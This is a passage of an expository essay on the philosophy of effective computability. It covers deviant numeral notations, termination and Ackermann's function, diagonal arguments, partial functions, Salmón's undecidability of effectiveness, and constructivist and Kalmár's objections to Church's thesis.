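The philosopher Carol Cleland argued in several papers between 1993 and 2004 that logicians have too narrow a view of effective procedures. For Cleland, a recipe for hollandaise sauce is effective because it describes a definite course of action that reliably produces hollandaise. She thinks a procedure's effectiveness depends on what its actions cause, so it can't be determined from the form of the instructions alone. She also thinks a Turing machine's table is at best an outline of a procedure, because it doesn't specify what actions its symbols stand for. If she is right, an everyday procedure might conceivably calculate a function that no Turing machine can.

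The usual reply is that the steps of a recipe are not exact in the required sense. "Whisk over a low heat until thick" leaves the cook to judge what is low and what is thick. A better recipe would give temperatures and times, but a cook can match those only approximately, so two cooks who follow it equally faithfully may make different sauces. By contrast, a clerk who has to copy a 7 either writes a 7 or makes a mistake. Small differences in handwriting don't matter, because the clerk has to distinguish the 7 from only finitely many other symbols, a limit that Turing made explicit.

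The reply works for sauces, but some everyday procedures, such as "Knit two, purl two, repeat to the end of the row", are as exact as arithmetic. However, anyone can copy the knitter's work on paper by writing K and P for the stitches, so knitting will not produce a function that a clerk cannot calculate. Cleland needs an exact everyday procedure that nobody can copy this way, and the recipe is not an example.

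In 1995 Leon Horsten and Herman Roelants raised another objection, that it is hard to see how procedures for handling physical things could have anything to do with functions of numbers. A sauce is not a number, so someone would have to decide which sauce stands for which number, but the same is true of pencil marks.

### Signs and numbers

A clerk who follows Euclid's algorithm works with the signs "1071" and "462", not with the numbers themselves. Shapiro, Snyder and Samuels (2022), in *Computability, Notation, and de re Knowledge of Numbers*, quote a 1982 paper in which Stewart Shapiro concluded that, strictly speaking, only functions from strings of signs to strings of signs are computable. To get a function of numbers, one must add a notation that specifies which number each string denotes.

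Rescorla illustrates this with a procedure that doubles a row of strokes. Suppose a clerk has four strokes and writes eight. If *n* strokes denote the number *n*, the clerk has gone from 4 to 8, and the function is 2*n*. Some textbooks use *n* + 1 strokes for *n*, so that 0 has a numeral. Then the clerk has gone from 3 to 7, and the function is 2*n* + 1. Others use *n* + 1 strokes for inputs and *n* for outputs, so the clerk has gone from 3 to 8, and the function is 2*n* + 2.

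These three conventions are harmless because they all make the same functions calculable, but some other notations change which functions those are. Suppose we number the Turing machines 0, 1, 2 and so on. It follows from Turing's work that no Turing machine can determine, for every *n*, whether machine *n* eventually halts when it starts with a blank tape. But if we write numerals in the ordinary way and add a star to the numeral for *n* whenever machine *n* halts, anyone who sees "17*" can tell immediately that machine 17 halts.

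An obvious complaint is that the clerk can't tell whether "17*" or plain "17" is the correct numeral. Rescorla uses a construction that avoids this, because every string is a correct numeral. In a version with decimal numerals, the even ones denote the numbers of the halting machines, in order of size, and the odd ones denote the rest. If machines 2, 3 and 7 halt and machines 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6 do not, the notation begins like this:

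| Numeral | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number it denotes | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The clerk finds out whether a machine halts by looking at the last digit of its number in this notation. Rescorla's own example concerns which sentences are provable in Peano Arithmetic, a standard formal system for the natural numbers. Copeland and Proudfoot (2003), in *Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability*, describe several similar tricks for the halting problem. Some change the notation for the input, and others change it for the output.

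This trick does not solve the halting problem, because writing 17 in the new notation requires knowing whether machine 17 halts. But it is unclear which condition on effective methods the trick violates, since the instruction to look at the last digit is finite and exact, and following it takes no ingenuity. Rescorla points out that Turing's conditions concern how a person handles signs and do not specify what the signs denote.

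Shapiro proved that the only functions calculable in every notation are those that are constant, or that return their argument unchanged, with at most finitely many exceptions. So if we tried to avoid the problem by counting a function as calculable only when it is calculable in every notation, even doubling would not count.

### Counting as a test

Shapiro proposed instead to accept a notation only if counting in it is effective, meaning that an effective method turns the numeral for any number *n* into the numeral for *n* + 1. Strokes, decimal numerals and Roman numerals all pass, but the halting notation fails. In the table above, counting from zero means writing the numerals 1, 3, 0, 2, 5 and so on. A clerk with a method for continuing this sequence could count up to machine 17 and look at the last digit, which would solve the halting problem.

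If every number has exactly one numeral, the test also excludes any notation that would change which functions are calculable. To translate a row of strokes into a notation that passes, the clerk starts with the numeral for zero and moves to the next numeral once for each stroke. To translate a numeral into strokes, the clerk counts up from zero until that numeral appears, writing a stroke at every step. A function that is calculable in either the notation or strokes is therefore calculable in the other, because the clerk can translate the argument, do the calculation and translate the result back.

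A weaker test will not do. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf once suggested in passing that being able to find the next numeral is equivalent to being able to tell which of two numerals denotes the larger number. Bazhenov and Kalociński (2022), in *Relatively Acceptable Notation*, point out that a known theorem refutes this. A simple notation shows how the two come apart:

- For every *n* there is a numeral a*n*.
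- If machine *n* halts at exactly its *s*th step, there is also a numeral b*n*,*s*. A clerk can check whether a given string of this kind is a numeral by following the machine for *s* steps.
- The order is a0, then b0,*s* if there is one, then a1, then b1,*s* if there is one, and so on. Each numeral denotes the number of numerals that come before it.

The clerk can easily compare any two numerals. But the next numeral after a17 is a18 if machine 17 runs forever, and b17,*s* for some *s* if it halts. A method for finding the next numeral would therefore again solve the halting problem.

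### The charge of circularity

Rescorla thinks the real defect of the halting notation is that nobody can work out which number a numeral denotes. He would therefore add to Turing's account the condition that a mechanical procedure can determine which number each sign denotes. This excludes the notations it should, but it creates a problem for the claim that Turing explained what it is to calculate a function of numbers. The explanation would now be that a function of numbers is calculable if a clerk can calculate it in a notation whose meaning is itself calculable. This is circular because it uses the idea of calculability to explain calculability. We could avoid the circularity by choosing one notation, such as strokes, but then we would have described only calculations in that notation.

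Rescorla accepts the Church-Turing thesis, and he grants that Turing may well have explained what it is to calculate with strings. Formulas are strings, so the negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem still holds.

Shapiro's test seems to avoid the circularity, because moving from one numeral to the next is an operation on strings. Rescorla gives two answers, one of which is a counterexample where a number may have several numerals. In a simplified version, the numeral (*k*, *m*) denotes the sum of *m* and the *k*th smallest member of some undecidable set. Counting is easy, since (5, 0) is followed by (5, 1). But no single method gives, for every *k*, the number that (*k*, 0) denotes.

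One can repair the test by also requiring a method for telling whether two numerals denote the same number, because the clerk can then count up from zero until a match appears. Rescorla concedes that this gives the right notations. *Representing Numbers* calls the added requirement a very strong assumption. It may be simpler to require that counting from the numeral for zero eventually reach every numeral. That excludes the counterexample, but it also excludes harmless notations in which a number has two names.

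Rescorla's other answer is that a test can pick out the right notations without explaining what makes them right. Requiring that a clerk be able to translate a notation into strokes picks out the right ones, but requiring translatability into the halting notation would not. The difference must be that we can tell what number a row of strokes denotes. He likewise regards effective counting as a consequence of being able to read a notation, although he admits that it comes much closer to an explanation.

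In *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability*, Copeland and Proudfoot (2010) defend Turing by proposing that a human computer working with strokes can do any numerical task that a human computer can do. If so, describing only calculations with strokes leaves out nothing important. Rescorla replied in 2012 that strokes are poorly suited to calculation, and that someone might believe a function is calculable with strokes but doubt that it is calculable with Roman numerals.

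Shapiro and colleagues don't think efficiency matters here, because the theory already ignores limits on time, paper and attention. They agree that nobody would work out 52⁴ in strokes, since the answer has 7,311,616 of them. They borrow the philosopher Saul Kripke's idea of a "buck-stopper", a term that leaves no room for the question "But which number is that?" For most of us, "24" is a buck-stopper and a row of 24 strokes is not. For a clerk with unlimited patience, a row of strokes is always a buck-stopper, because it displays the number it denotes. Counting matters for a similar reason, since we use numbers to say how many things there are and where something comes in an order, and both uses depend on being able to go from one number to the next.

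This is a good reason to prefer strokes to the halting notation, and it rests on what numbers are, not on calculability. It does not fully answer Rescorla, who would still ask what all the other usable notations have in common. One could answer that a clerk can translate them into strokes. Rescorla objected that this does not explain why strokes are a good notation to translate into, but Shapiro and colleagues have now explained why.

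*On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) takes a different approach.

This 2018 paper builds on work by Boker and Dershowitz, who asked whether the same model of computation can compute strictly more functions under one representation than under another. It treats a coding of expressions by numbers as intuitively computable if the coding preserves computability between the two domains. This criterion doesn't require a prior idea of a calculable step from a sign to a number. But it assumes that we already know which functions of numbers are computable, so it can separate good codings from bad ones but doesn't explain what Rescorla wanted explained.

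## Termination after finitely many steps

Exact instructions can still lead a clerk into a search that never ends, like the search for 3 in the small proof system above. The modern definition rules this out by requiring the right result after finitely many steps. This requirement has a stricter and a looser relative:

- *Termination.* Every run ends, though nobody needs to know when.
- *Bounded termination.* Every run ends within a number of steps that one can state before starting.
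- *One-sided termination.* A run ends if the answer is "yes". If the answer is "no", the clerk goes on forever.

The standard definition requires a method to stop after finitely many steps on every input. In 1926, Hermann also required that an upper bound on the number of steps can be given in advance. A search for a proof is guaranteed to stop only if a proof exists.

### Searches that never report failure

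However long a clerk has searched for a proof of a first-order formula, the shortest proof may be longer than anything checked so far.

A calculable limit on the length of proofs would solve this problem. If the clerk could calculate from the formula how long its shortest proof could be, the clerk could search up to that length and answer "no" if no proof was found. Hermann's limits on degrees turned a one-sided search into a decision procedure in this way. But first-order logic has no decision procedure, so for any calculable limit, some provable formula has only longer proofs.

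### Limits stated in advance

Suppose a clerk can test whether any two numbers *x* and *y* stand in a certain relation, and that for every *x* some *y* passes the test. The clerk can then find the least such *y* by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, recalls that as Church's student he considered this search effective "even if one can give in advance no bound" for *y*.

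For example, the clerk can find the next prime after *x* by testing *x* + 1, *x* + 2 and so on. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes shows that the search ends no later than *x*! + 1, where *x*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *x*. For *x* = 7 this limit is 5,041, but the clerk stops at 11 whether or not they know the limit. Knowing that there are infinitely many primes is enough to be sure that the search ends.

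Rogers considered requiring an advance estimate of the number of steps but decided against it, and most definitions don't mention one. One difficulty is that the requirement can easily turn out to exclude nothing. If a method always ends, the clerk can count the steps for a given input by following the method. The number of steps is therefore effectively calculable, so every effective method has a calculable limit. To exclude any method, the requirement must ask for a limit that the clerk can calculate by simpler means.

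The *primitive recursive* functions are a natural choice. They start from zero, the function that adds 1, and functions that return one of their arguments. We build the rest by substituting functions into each other and by primitive recursion, which defines a function by its value at 0 and a rule for getting its value at *y* + 1 from *y* and its value at *y*. Multiplication, for example, has the equations *x* × 0 = 0 and *x* × (*y* + 1) = (*x* × *y*) + *x*. The clerk knows before starting that finding *x* × 5 takes five applications of the second equation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020), nearly all the functions of ordinary number theory are primitive recursive.

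Any function that a Turing machine can compute within a primitive recursive number of steps is primitive recursive. Requiring such a limit would therefore leave only the primitive recursive functions.

### Ackermann's function

In 1926 Hilbert considered a sequence of operations that includes addition, multiplication and exponentiation, where each operation consists of repeating the one before. The operation after exponentiation builds towers of powers. Each of these operations is primitive recursive, but Hilbert expected that a function taking the position in the sequence as one of its arguments would not be. Wilhelm Ackermann proved this in 1928. Rózsa Péter published a simpler function of the same kind in 1935, and the version now usually called Ackermann's function has three equations:

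- *A*(0, *x*) = *x* + 1
- *A*(*i* + 1, 0) = *A*(*i*, 1)
- *A*(*i* + 1, *x* + 1) = *A*(*i*, *A*(*i* + 1, *x*))

To find *A*(1, 1), the clerk uses the third equation to get *A*(0, *A*(1, 0)), the second to get *A*(0, *A*(0, 1)), and the first twice to get *A*(0, 2) and then 3. Here are some more values:

| | *x* = 0 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *i* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *i* = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
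| *i* = 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| *i* = 3 | 5 | 13 | 29 | 61 |
| *i* = 4 | 13 | 65,533 | 2^65536 − 3 | 2^(2^65536) − 3 |

Calculating *A*(1, 1) takes 4 steps, *A*(3, 3) takes 2,432, and *A*(4, 1) takes 2,862,984,010. The calculation of *A*(4, 2) is too long for anyone ever to write out.

These calculations always end, but this isn't obvious, because the third equation puts one value of *A* inside another, and the inner value may be enormous. We can prove it row by row. Every calculation in row 0 takes one step. We assume that every calculation in row *i* ends. Then the calculation of *A*(*i* + 1, 0) ends, because it turns into one in row *i*. To find *A*(*i* + 1, 1), the clerk finds *A*(*i* + 1, 0) and then one more value in row *i*, so this calculation ends too. The same reasoning covers *A*(*i* + 1, 2) and the rest of the row, and then every later row.

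This proof gives no limit on the number of steps, and no primitive recursive limit exists. For any primitive recursive function *f* of one number, Ackermann's function has a row *i* such that *f*(*x*) < *A*(*i*, *x*) for every *x*. If *A*(*x*, *x*) were primitive recursive, some row *i* would satisfy *A*(*x*, *x*) < *A*(*i*, *x*) for every *x*. Setting *x* = *i* would then give *A*(*i*, *i*) < *A*(*i*, *i*), which is impossible. Since no step raises a number by more than 1, the length of the calculation must also outgrow every primitive recursive function.

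Requiring a primitive recursive limit would thus exclude a method that consists of three short equations, takes no ingenuity and always ends.

### The diagonal argument

Allowing more limits than the primitive recursive ones would still not be enough, as a general argument about lists of functions shows.

Suppose that a list *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on contains exactly the effectively calculable total functions of one number, and that the list is effective. This means that a clerk who is given *n* can write out instructions for calculating *fₙ* by rote. Now define a new function:

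*g*(*n*) = *fₙ*(*n*) + 1

To find *g*(5), the clerk writes out the instructions for *f*₅, follows them for the argument 5 and adds 1. The calculation always ends, because *f*₅ is total. So *g* is an effectively calculable total function and must be on the list, say as *fₖ*. But then *fₖ*(*k*) = *g*(*k*) = *fₖ*(*k*) + 1, which is impossible, so no such list exists.

Cantor's argument showed that some functions have no effective method. Here the function *g* does have one, so no effective list of total functions can include every function a clerk can calculate.

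The primitive recursive functions can be effectively listed, because a clerk can recognize a primitive recursive definition by its form. In 1934, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used this list to construct, by diagonalization, a calculable function that is not primitive recursive, without having to make it grow as fast as Ackermann's. Adding this function to the list still omits a calculable function, since the longer list has its own diagonal function.

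The argument also applies to limits on the number of steps. Suppose a method is acceptable only if it keeps within one of an effective list of calculable limits. For each set of instructions and each limit, a clerk follows the instructions up to the limit and writes 0 if there is no result by then. This gives an effective list of total functions that includes every function with an acceptable method. The diagonal function for this list is effectively calculable but has no acceptable method. So requiring methods to finish within a limit either excludes nothing or excludes functions that a clerk can calculate by a method that always ends.

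### How partial functions block the contradiction

If we can write every method in a single exact notation, we can easily list all sets of instructions. (For Turing's tables, this assumption amounts to the Church-Turing thesis.) Let *pₙ* be the function that the *n*th set of instructions calculates. Some of these functions are partial because their instructions never lead to a value for certain arguments.

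We can still define *d*(*n*) = *pₙ*(*n*) + 1, with no value when *pₙ*(*n*) has none. A clerk can calculate *d* wherever it has a value, so *d* is on the list as *pₖ* for some *k*. If *pₖ*(*k*) had a value, it would equal *pₖ*(*k*) + 1, which is impossible, so it has none. A clerk who tries to calculate *d*(*k*) must follow the *k*th set of instructions for the argument *k*. But those are the instructions for *d*, so the clerk must start the same task again and never gets to add 1.

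We can fill the gaps by writing 0 whenever *pₙ*(*n*) has no value. The result is a total function that differs from every function on the list, so no effective method calculates it. A clerk could calculate it if there were an effective way to tell whether *pₙ*(*n*) has a value, so there is no effective way to tell.

Kleene discovered the importance of termination when he tried to refute Church's early 1934 proposal that the effectively calculable functions are exactly the lambda-definable ones. He planned to list the lambda-definable functions and add 1 along the diagonal, which would give a calculable function that was not lambda-definable. But a formula of the lambda calculus, when applied to the formula for a number, may allow endless substitutions without ever becoming the formula for a number. To list only total functions, Kleene would have had to pick out the formulas that always yield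 a number. He quickly realized that this cannot be done effectively, and "became overnight a supporter of the thesis".

Kleene's failure was good but not conclusive evidence that lambda-definability was the correct definition of the calculable total functions. Any correct definition has to resist the diagonal argument, as lambda-definability does and primitive recursion doesn't. But a definition can resist it and still be too narrow. For example, the calculable total functions whose values are all even can't be effectively listed either, because adding 2 to each value on the diagonal would give another such function that isn't on the list. Kleene had also spent two years showing that one calculable function after another was lambda-definable, including the function that takes each number to the one before it, which Church had almost convinced himself was not.

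### Whether the Church-Turing thesis covers partial functions

Church and Turing deliberately avoided partial functions in 1936, and Kleene brought them into the theory in 1938. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions* points out that Kleene's 1952 statement of the thesis still concerns only total functions. Other logicians extend the thesis to partial functions, and some, including Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey, see two separate theses.

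Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object to the extension in their book *Plural Logic*. Their target is the supposedly easy direction, that every partial function a Turing machine computes has an algorithm. They compare two functions of formulas:

- *g* has the value 1 if the formula is provable and 0 if it is not.
- *h* has the value 1 if the formula is provable and no value if it is not.

No Turing machine computes *g*, but a Turing machine can compute *h* by searching for a proof. Oliver and Smiley think that *h* has no algorithm either. They hold that an adequate algorithm for a partial function has to report when the function has no value, and an algorithm that did this for *h* would decide first-order logic. When *h* has no value, the proof search never stops, so they call it a "partial algorithm".

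In *Partial functions and Church's Thesis* (Logic Matters, 2026), Peter Smith accepts all the mathematics but not the requirement that an algorithm report a missing value. He cites a remark of Gödel's that Hao Wang recorded in the 1970s: "A sometimes unsuccessful procedure, if sharply defined, still is a procedure". Smith thinks that logicians now generally use "algorithm" this way and are not confused in doing so. Recent work by Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, supports him. It defines algorithms as graphs whose edges carry partial operations, and gives a program an outcome only if its run reaches a final state.

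The diagonal argument is a further reason to side with Smith. If every algorithm had to end with either a value or a report that there is none, we could take any effective list of algorithms, fill the gaps with 0, and calculate a diagonal function that no algorithm on the list computes. So there would be no effective list of all algorithms, and no rote way to recognize an algorithm. Procedures that may run forever are easier to define precisely, because whether something is such a procedure depends only on its instructions. Gödel also thought the idea of a mechanical procedure was clearer without the requirement that it always end.

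Little else depends on the dispute. The negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem concerns only the total function *g*, and nobody in the dispute thinks *g* has an algorithm.

### No test for effectiveness

Salmón proved in *The Decision Problem for Effective Procedures* (2023) that there is no effective test for whether a given procedure is effective. His proof starts directly from the informal idea of effectiveness.

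Salmón calls a procedure for finding out whether things have a certain property a *judgment procedure* if it has instructions for concluding "yes" and for concluding "no". It need not be reliable, so pulling petals off a daisy to find out whether someone loves you counts. A decision procedure is an effective judgment procedure. Some judgment procedures apply to judgment procedures, including themselves. For example, one might check whether a judgment procedure has an odd number of steps. If it has an odd number of steps itself, it gives "yes" when applied to itself, and Salmón calls it *self-certifying*.

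He first proves a lemma: no decision procedure determines which judgment procedures are both effective and self-certifying.

1. Suppose there is one, and call it *D*.
2. Let *N* be the same procedure with the answers reversed. *N* gives "yes" for every judgment procedure that is not both effective and self-certifying, and "no" for the others. Since *D* is effective, so is *N*.
3. Apply *N* to itself. If the result is "yes", *N* is self-certifying as well as effective, so the correct result was "no".
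4. If the result is "no", *N* is not self-certifying, so the correct result was "yes".
5. An effective procedure must give a correct result, and *N* cannot. So *D* does not exist.

The theorem follows quickly. Suppose that *E* is an effective test of whether a judgment procedure is effective. Given any judgment procedure *P* that applies to judgment procedures, a clerk could then do the following:

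1. Use *E* to find out whether *P* is effective. If it is not, answer "no".
2. If *P* is effective, apply *P* to itself. This must end, because *P* is effective.
3. Give the answer that *P* gave.

The clerk would get "yes" exactly when *P* is effective and self-certifying. The lemma rules out such a decision procedure, so *E* does not exist.

Apart from logic, the proof assumes only that a finite series of effective steps is an effective procedure if each step works on the original input or on the result of an earlier step. Salmón considers this a truism, and it is hard to see how anyone could deny it. The proof does not mention Turing machines or recursive functions, and it does not use the Church-Turing thesis.

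The idea of a judgment procedure is less secure. Salmón also considers these instructions: find out whether a given judgment procedure is self-certifying, then answer "no" if it is and "yes" if it is not. Applying them to themselves leads to a contradiction, even without the assumption that they are effective. Salmón concludes that they do not describe a judgment procedure. A zbMATH reviewer of *The decision problem for effective procedures* (2023) asks which step fails to be an instruction, and why. The reviewer wonders how, if we can't tell, we can judge a thesis about what people can do by following instructions.

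The obvious step to question is "find out whether it is self-certifying", which names a result without telling the clerk how to reach it. Salmón can't ban such steps, because he allows judgment procedures that are not effective, including some for validity in first-order logic. But we could restrict the theorem to instructions that a clerk can follow, even if the process never ends. The proof would still work, because it builds new procedures only from effective ones.

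### What a proposed decision procedure needs

In a shorter companion paper, *Effective Procedures* (2023), Salmon concludes that a proposed decision procedure is not a complete solution to a decision problem until someone also argues that it is effective. For Euclid's algorithm, the shrinking remainders show that the work ends, and a separate argument about common divisors shows that the answer is right. The argument is often so obvious that nobody bothers to give it. But no rote method supplies it in every case, so finding it may take ingenuity even though following the procedure does not. (Whether it has to be a constructive proof is a separate dispute.)

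The theorem also implies that a definition of "effective" is wrong if a clerk can always tell by rote whether a procedure satisfies it. The best we can have, in Salmon's words, is "a correct checklist without providing a test". The four modern conditions are such a checklist, and termination is one that a clerk cannot always check. Special classes of procedures can still have tests. For example, a clerk can recognize a primitive recursive definition by its form, and calculations from such definitions always end.

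This is closely related to the halting problem for Turing machines, which Salmon illustrates with an example from Gary Mar. A clerk checks whether 4 is the sum of two primes, then 6, then 8 and so on, and stops at the first even number that is not. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, so the search ends if and only if the conjecture is false. A general test for halting would therefore settle the conjecture. The search itself is not a judgment procedure in Salmon's sense, because no step lets the clerk conclude that the conjecture is true.

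Turing proved that no Turing machine solves the halting problem, but we need the Church-Turing thesis to conclude that no clerk can either. Salmon's theorem is directly about effective procedures. It also concerns more than halting, because a procedure can always halt and still not be effective. For example, the single instruction "write 'no'" always halts, but it is not an effective test for tautologies.

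Effectiveness is also harder to test than halting. Halting has a one-sided procedure, in which the clerk follows the machine step by step and answers "yes" if it halts. No such procedure can tell whether a set of instructions gives a value for every argument. If one existed, a clerk could apply it to all sets of instructions in turn, doing a few steps on each and returning later to do more, and write down every set that got a "yes". This would produce an effective list of exactly the calculable total functions, which the diagonal argument rules out.

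## Whether the method must be known

By the usual definition, a function is effectively calculable if there is an effective method for finding its values, even if nobody knows that method. Salmon makes this explicit by allowing the procedure to be "known or unknown". A decision problem is solvable if a decision procedure for it exists, but it is solved only once somebody has produced one, or at least a method for producing one.

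### A constant function

The continuum hypothesis says that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size either as the set of natural numbers or as the set of all real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of set theory cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it, assuming in both cases that the axioms are consistent. Now let *c*(*n*) be 1 for every *n* if the hypothesis is true, and 0 for every *n* if it is false. Here are two methods:

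- Whatever the argument is, write 1.
- Whatever the argument is, write 0.

A clerk can follow either method without thought, and one of them gives the right value for every argument. So *c* is effectively calculable on the classical reading, although nobody knows which method calculates it, and it can't be proved from the standard axioms which one does.

This sounds odd because the description of *c* is so hard to use. But logicians normally treat calculability as a property of the function, not of its description. The function that is always 1 is calculable, and if the continuum hypothesis is true, *c* is that function, described indirectly. According to *The Debate about Church's Thesis and its Converse* (2010), the philosopher G. Lee Bowie disagreed in 1974, arguing that whether a function is effectively computable depends on how we describe it. Someone who thinks that the continuum hypothesis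 is neither true nor false can also reject the example, on the grounds that the definition of *c* does not pick out a function.

A second example has infinitely many candidate methods. Let *r*(*n*) be 1 if the decimal expansion of π contains at least *n* consecutive 7s, and 0 if it does not. A clerk who works out digits until such a run appears will never stop if there is none. But a method that always stops exists, because π either contains runs of 7s of every length or has a longest run. In the first case, *r*(*n*) is always 1. In the second, the clerk only has to compare *n* with the length *k* of the longest run. The correct method is very short in both cases, but we cannot tell from this argument which method it is.

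This argument depends on the words "at least". It fails for a run of exactly *n* 7s, with other digits on both sides, because the lengths that occur might follow no simple rule.

### The constructive objection

Constructive mathematicians hold that a proof that something exists must show how to find it, so they do not accept that the argument about *c* proves there is a method. Tor Sandqvist, who discussed an example of the same form in a 2016 book review, thinks a constructivist would also deny that anyone has defined a function.

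Sandqvist also distinguishes two complaints that writers on the subject tend to conflate. The first, which applies to *c*, is that nobody has given the clerk proper instructions. The second, which arises in other cases, is that the clerk has good instructions but no assurance that following them will lead to a result. The dispute about Church's definition is mostly about the second.

In a footnote to his 1936 paper, Church anticipated the objection that a procedure does not provide an effective calculation unless there is a constructive proof that it will reach the value. He answered that a reader who objects on these grounds should take "there is" in the definition constructively, and he left it to the reader to decide what counts as constructive.

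Rózsa Péter argued that this does not work. She challenged Church's thesis in a talk at a colloquium on constructivity in Amsterdam in 1957, which Szabó (2021), in *Péter on Church's Thesis, Constructivity and Computers*, discusses. Her objection concerns the definition of a recursive function, which, spelled out, uses the idea of existence twice:

- There is a finite system of equations for the function.
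- For every argument, there is a derivation of exactly one value from these equations.

If we read the second line classically, it may be true even if nobody can show it, and a clerk who starts looking for a derivation may have no reason to expect one. Péter did not see why we should call such a function calculable. If we read the line constructively, it means that we have a method which, for every argument, produces a derivation after finitely many steps. But such a method is what we were trying to define, so the definition of an effectively calculable function would be circular.

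Arend Heyting, the Dutch logician who organized the colloquium, raised a similar worry about circularity. He also offered supposed counterexamples to the claim that every recursive function is calculable, using properties that only finitely many numbers have. A finite table decides any such property, so the property is recursive, but we will probably never know a method for Heyting's examples. They belong with *c*, because we lack the instructions.

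The diagonal argument rules out escaping the circle by defining computability through special kinds of recursion, such as primitive recursion, whose calculations obviously end. Kleene pointed out in 1936 that, for the same reason, an adequate definition cannot give a constructive way to tell whether a set of equations always yields a value. Péter, who had studied the special kinds for years, remarked that nobody knew of a recursive function outside all of them, so it was unclear how much the choice between the two readings mattered.

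### The classical reply

The classical answer is that whether a procedure ends does not depend on whether anyone can prove that it does. A clerk following Euclid's algorithm would have reached the answer even before anyone had noticed that the remainders shrink. If "there is" means the same in "there is a derivation" as it does in ordinary mathematical statements such as "there is a prime greater than 100", the definition does not mention calculability and so is not circular.

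Gödel took this view when he defined the general recursive functions in 1934. Jacques Herbrand, whose ideas he was adapting, had wanted a proof that the function always has a value, using only the very elementary methods that Hilbert's school called finitist. Gödel required only that the function always have a value, without a proof that it does. Szabó (2017), in *Human and Machine Computation*, quotes Wilfried Sieg as calling this an "absolutely crucial step" because it separated recursive functions from a restricted idea of proof.

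The drawback is that *c* counts as calculable. This seems acceptable, because the constructive requirement would make calculability change with time, so that a function could become calculable when someone found the right proof.

The two sides can disagree even about a search whose instructions are completely clear. Suppose the assumption that the search never ends leads to a contradiction. A classical mathematician concludes that the search ends. Heyting and other followers of L. E. J. Brouwer would not, because the proof does not show when it ends. Andrei Markov, who led a school of constructive mathematics in the Soviet Union, accepted the conclusion, since the clerk can find out when the search ends by carrying it out. Constructivists therefore give different answers to the question that Church left to his readers.

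Sandqvist doubts that the constructivist can avoid circularity by refusing to identify calculable functions with recursive ones. On the standard constructive explanation of "every", we may assert that every number has some property only if we have a method that gives, for each number, a proof that it does. But recognizing that the method works for each number means recognizing another claim about every number, which starts a regress even if we never mention recursive functions. The regress is a problem for justifying constructive reasoning without presupposing any of it, but not for describing what constructive mathematicians mean. According to Sandqvist, constructive mathematicians have come to treat the idea of a constructive function as basic and clear enough to use without defining it in terms of recursiveness. Gödel also moved toward this view.

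The negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem holds whether or not a method must be known. The constructive requirement can only narrow the class of functions that count as calculable, and if no method exists, nobody can know one.

### Kalmár's argument

Péter and Heyting worried that some recursive functions might not deserve to be called calculable. László Kalmár, a Hungarian logician and a colleague of Péter's, had the opposite worry, that people might be able to calculate functions that are not recursive. Szabó (2017), in *Kalmár's Argument Against the Plausibility of Church's Thesis*, notes that Kalmár's paper is one of the few against the thesis. Kalmár presented the argument at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in 1956 and at the Amsterdam colloquium in 1957. The English version came out in 1959, but Kalmár (1957) gives a detailed Hungarian version in *Az ún. megoldhatatlan matematikai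 problémákra vonatkozó kutatások alapjául szolgáló Church-féle hipotézisről*. The title refers to Church's hypothesis as the basis of research on "so-called unsolvable" problems.

Kalmár first insisted that Church's theorem concerns an infinite family of questions and identifies no single question that nobody can answer. In fact, for any recursive function that supposedly answers every question in the family, the usual proof gives the correct answer to a particular question and shows that the function gives the opposite answer. Kalmár then argued that a single unanswerable question does follow if we add Church's thesis and classical logic.

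He used a function of Kleene's, but the halting problem gives one of the same form. Let *h*(*n*) be the number of the step at which Turing machine *n* halts when it starts with a blank tape, or 0 if it never halts. The argument then runs as follows:

1. No Turing machine computes *h*, because it would solve the halting problem. By Church's thesis, *h* is not effectively calculable.
2. If machine *n* halts, we can find *h*(*n*) by following the machine until it does.
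3. If we can prove by any correct means that machine *n* never halts, we know that *h*(*n*) is 0. A proof has finitely many steps, so this takes finitely many steps too.
4. We can do both at once. We follow the machine and meanwhile try to prove that it never halts, and we stop as soon as either attempt succeeds.
5. If this procedure gave a value for every *n*, *h* would be effectively calculable. So the thesis implies that for some *n* it gives none.
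6. For that *n*, the machine never halts, and no correct means of any kind can prove that it never halts.

The second attempt sometimes succeeds where the first cannot. Suppose a machine lists the numbers provable in the small proof system above and halts if it reaches 3. A person following the machine step by step would never finish, but one who notices that the list can never contain a multiple of 3 can write down 0 and stop.

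Step 6 gives a true statement that nobody could ever prove. Because it is true, it can't be refuted by correct means either. Kalmár could have accepted a question with no discoverable answer, but he found it incredible that the argument should also reveal the answer. He rejected the conclusion on philosophical grounds as well. The statement concerns whole numbers and simple arithmetic, so he took it to describe quantitative facts about real objects, and he believed that people can come to know the laws of objective reality. He called the supposed consequence of the thesis agnostic and Kantian.

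Kalmár challenged anyone who doubts that the procedure works to name an *n* and prove that the procedure gives no value for it. Nobody can do this, because the proof would have to show, among other things, that machine *n* never halts, and as soon as we had that proof, the procedure would end with the value 0.

Kalmár wanted to show only that the thesis is implausible, and did not regard any of this as a refutation. He explains on the first page of his English paper, which Ádám and Dömösi (1986) reproduce in *Kalmár László*, that the thesis cannot be "proved or disproved in the exact mathematical sense", because only one of the two notions it equates has an exact definition.

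### Why the procedure is not effective

Elliott Mendelson, an American logician, answered the critics in a 1963 paper, *On Some Recent Criticism of Church's Thesis*. He replied to Kalmár that the procedure is not an effective method. If so, step 5 fails, because the procedure might give a value for every *n* without making *h* effectively calculable. The thesis would then not imply that the procedure ever fails.

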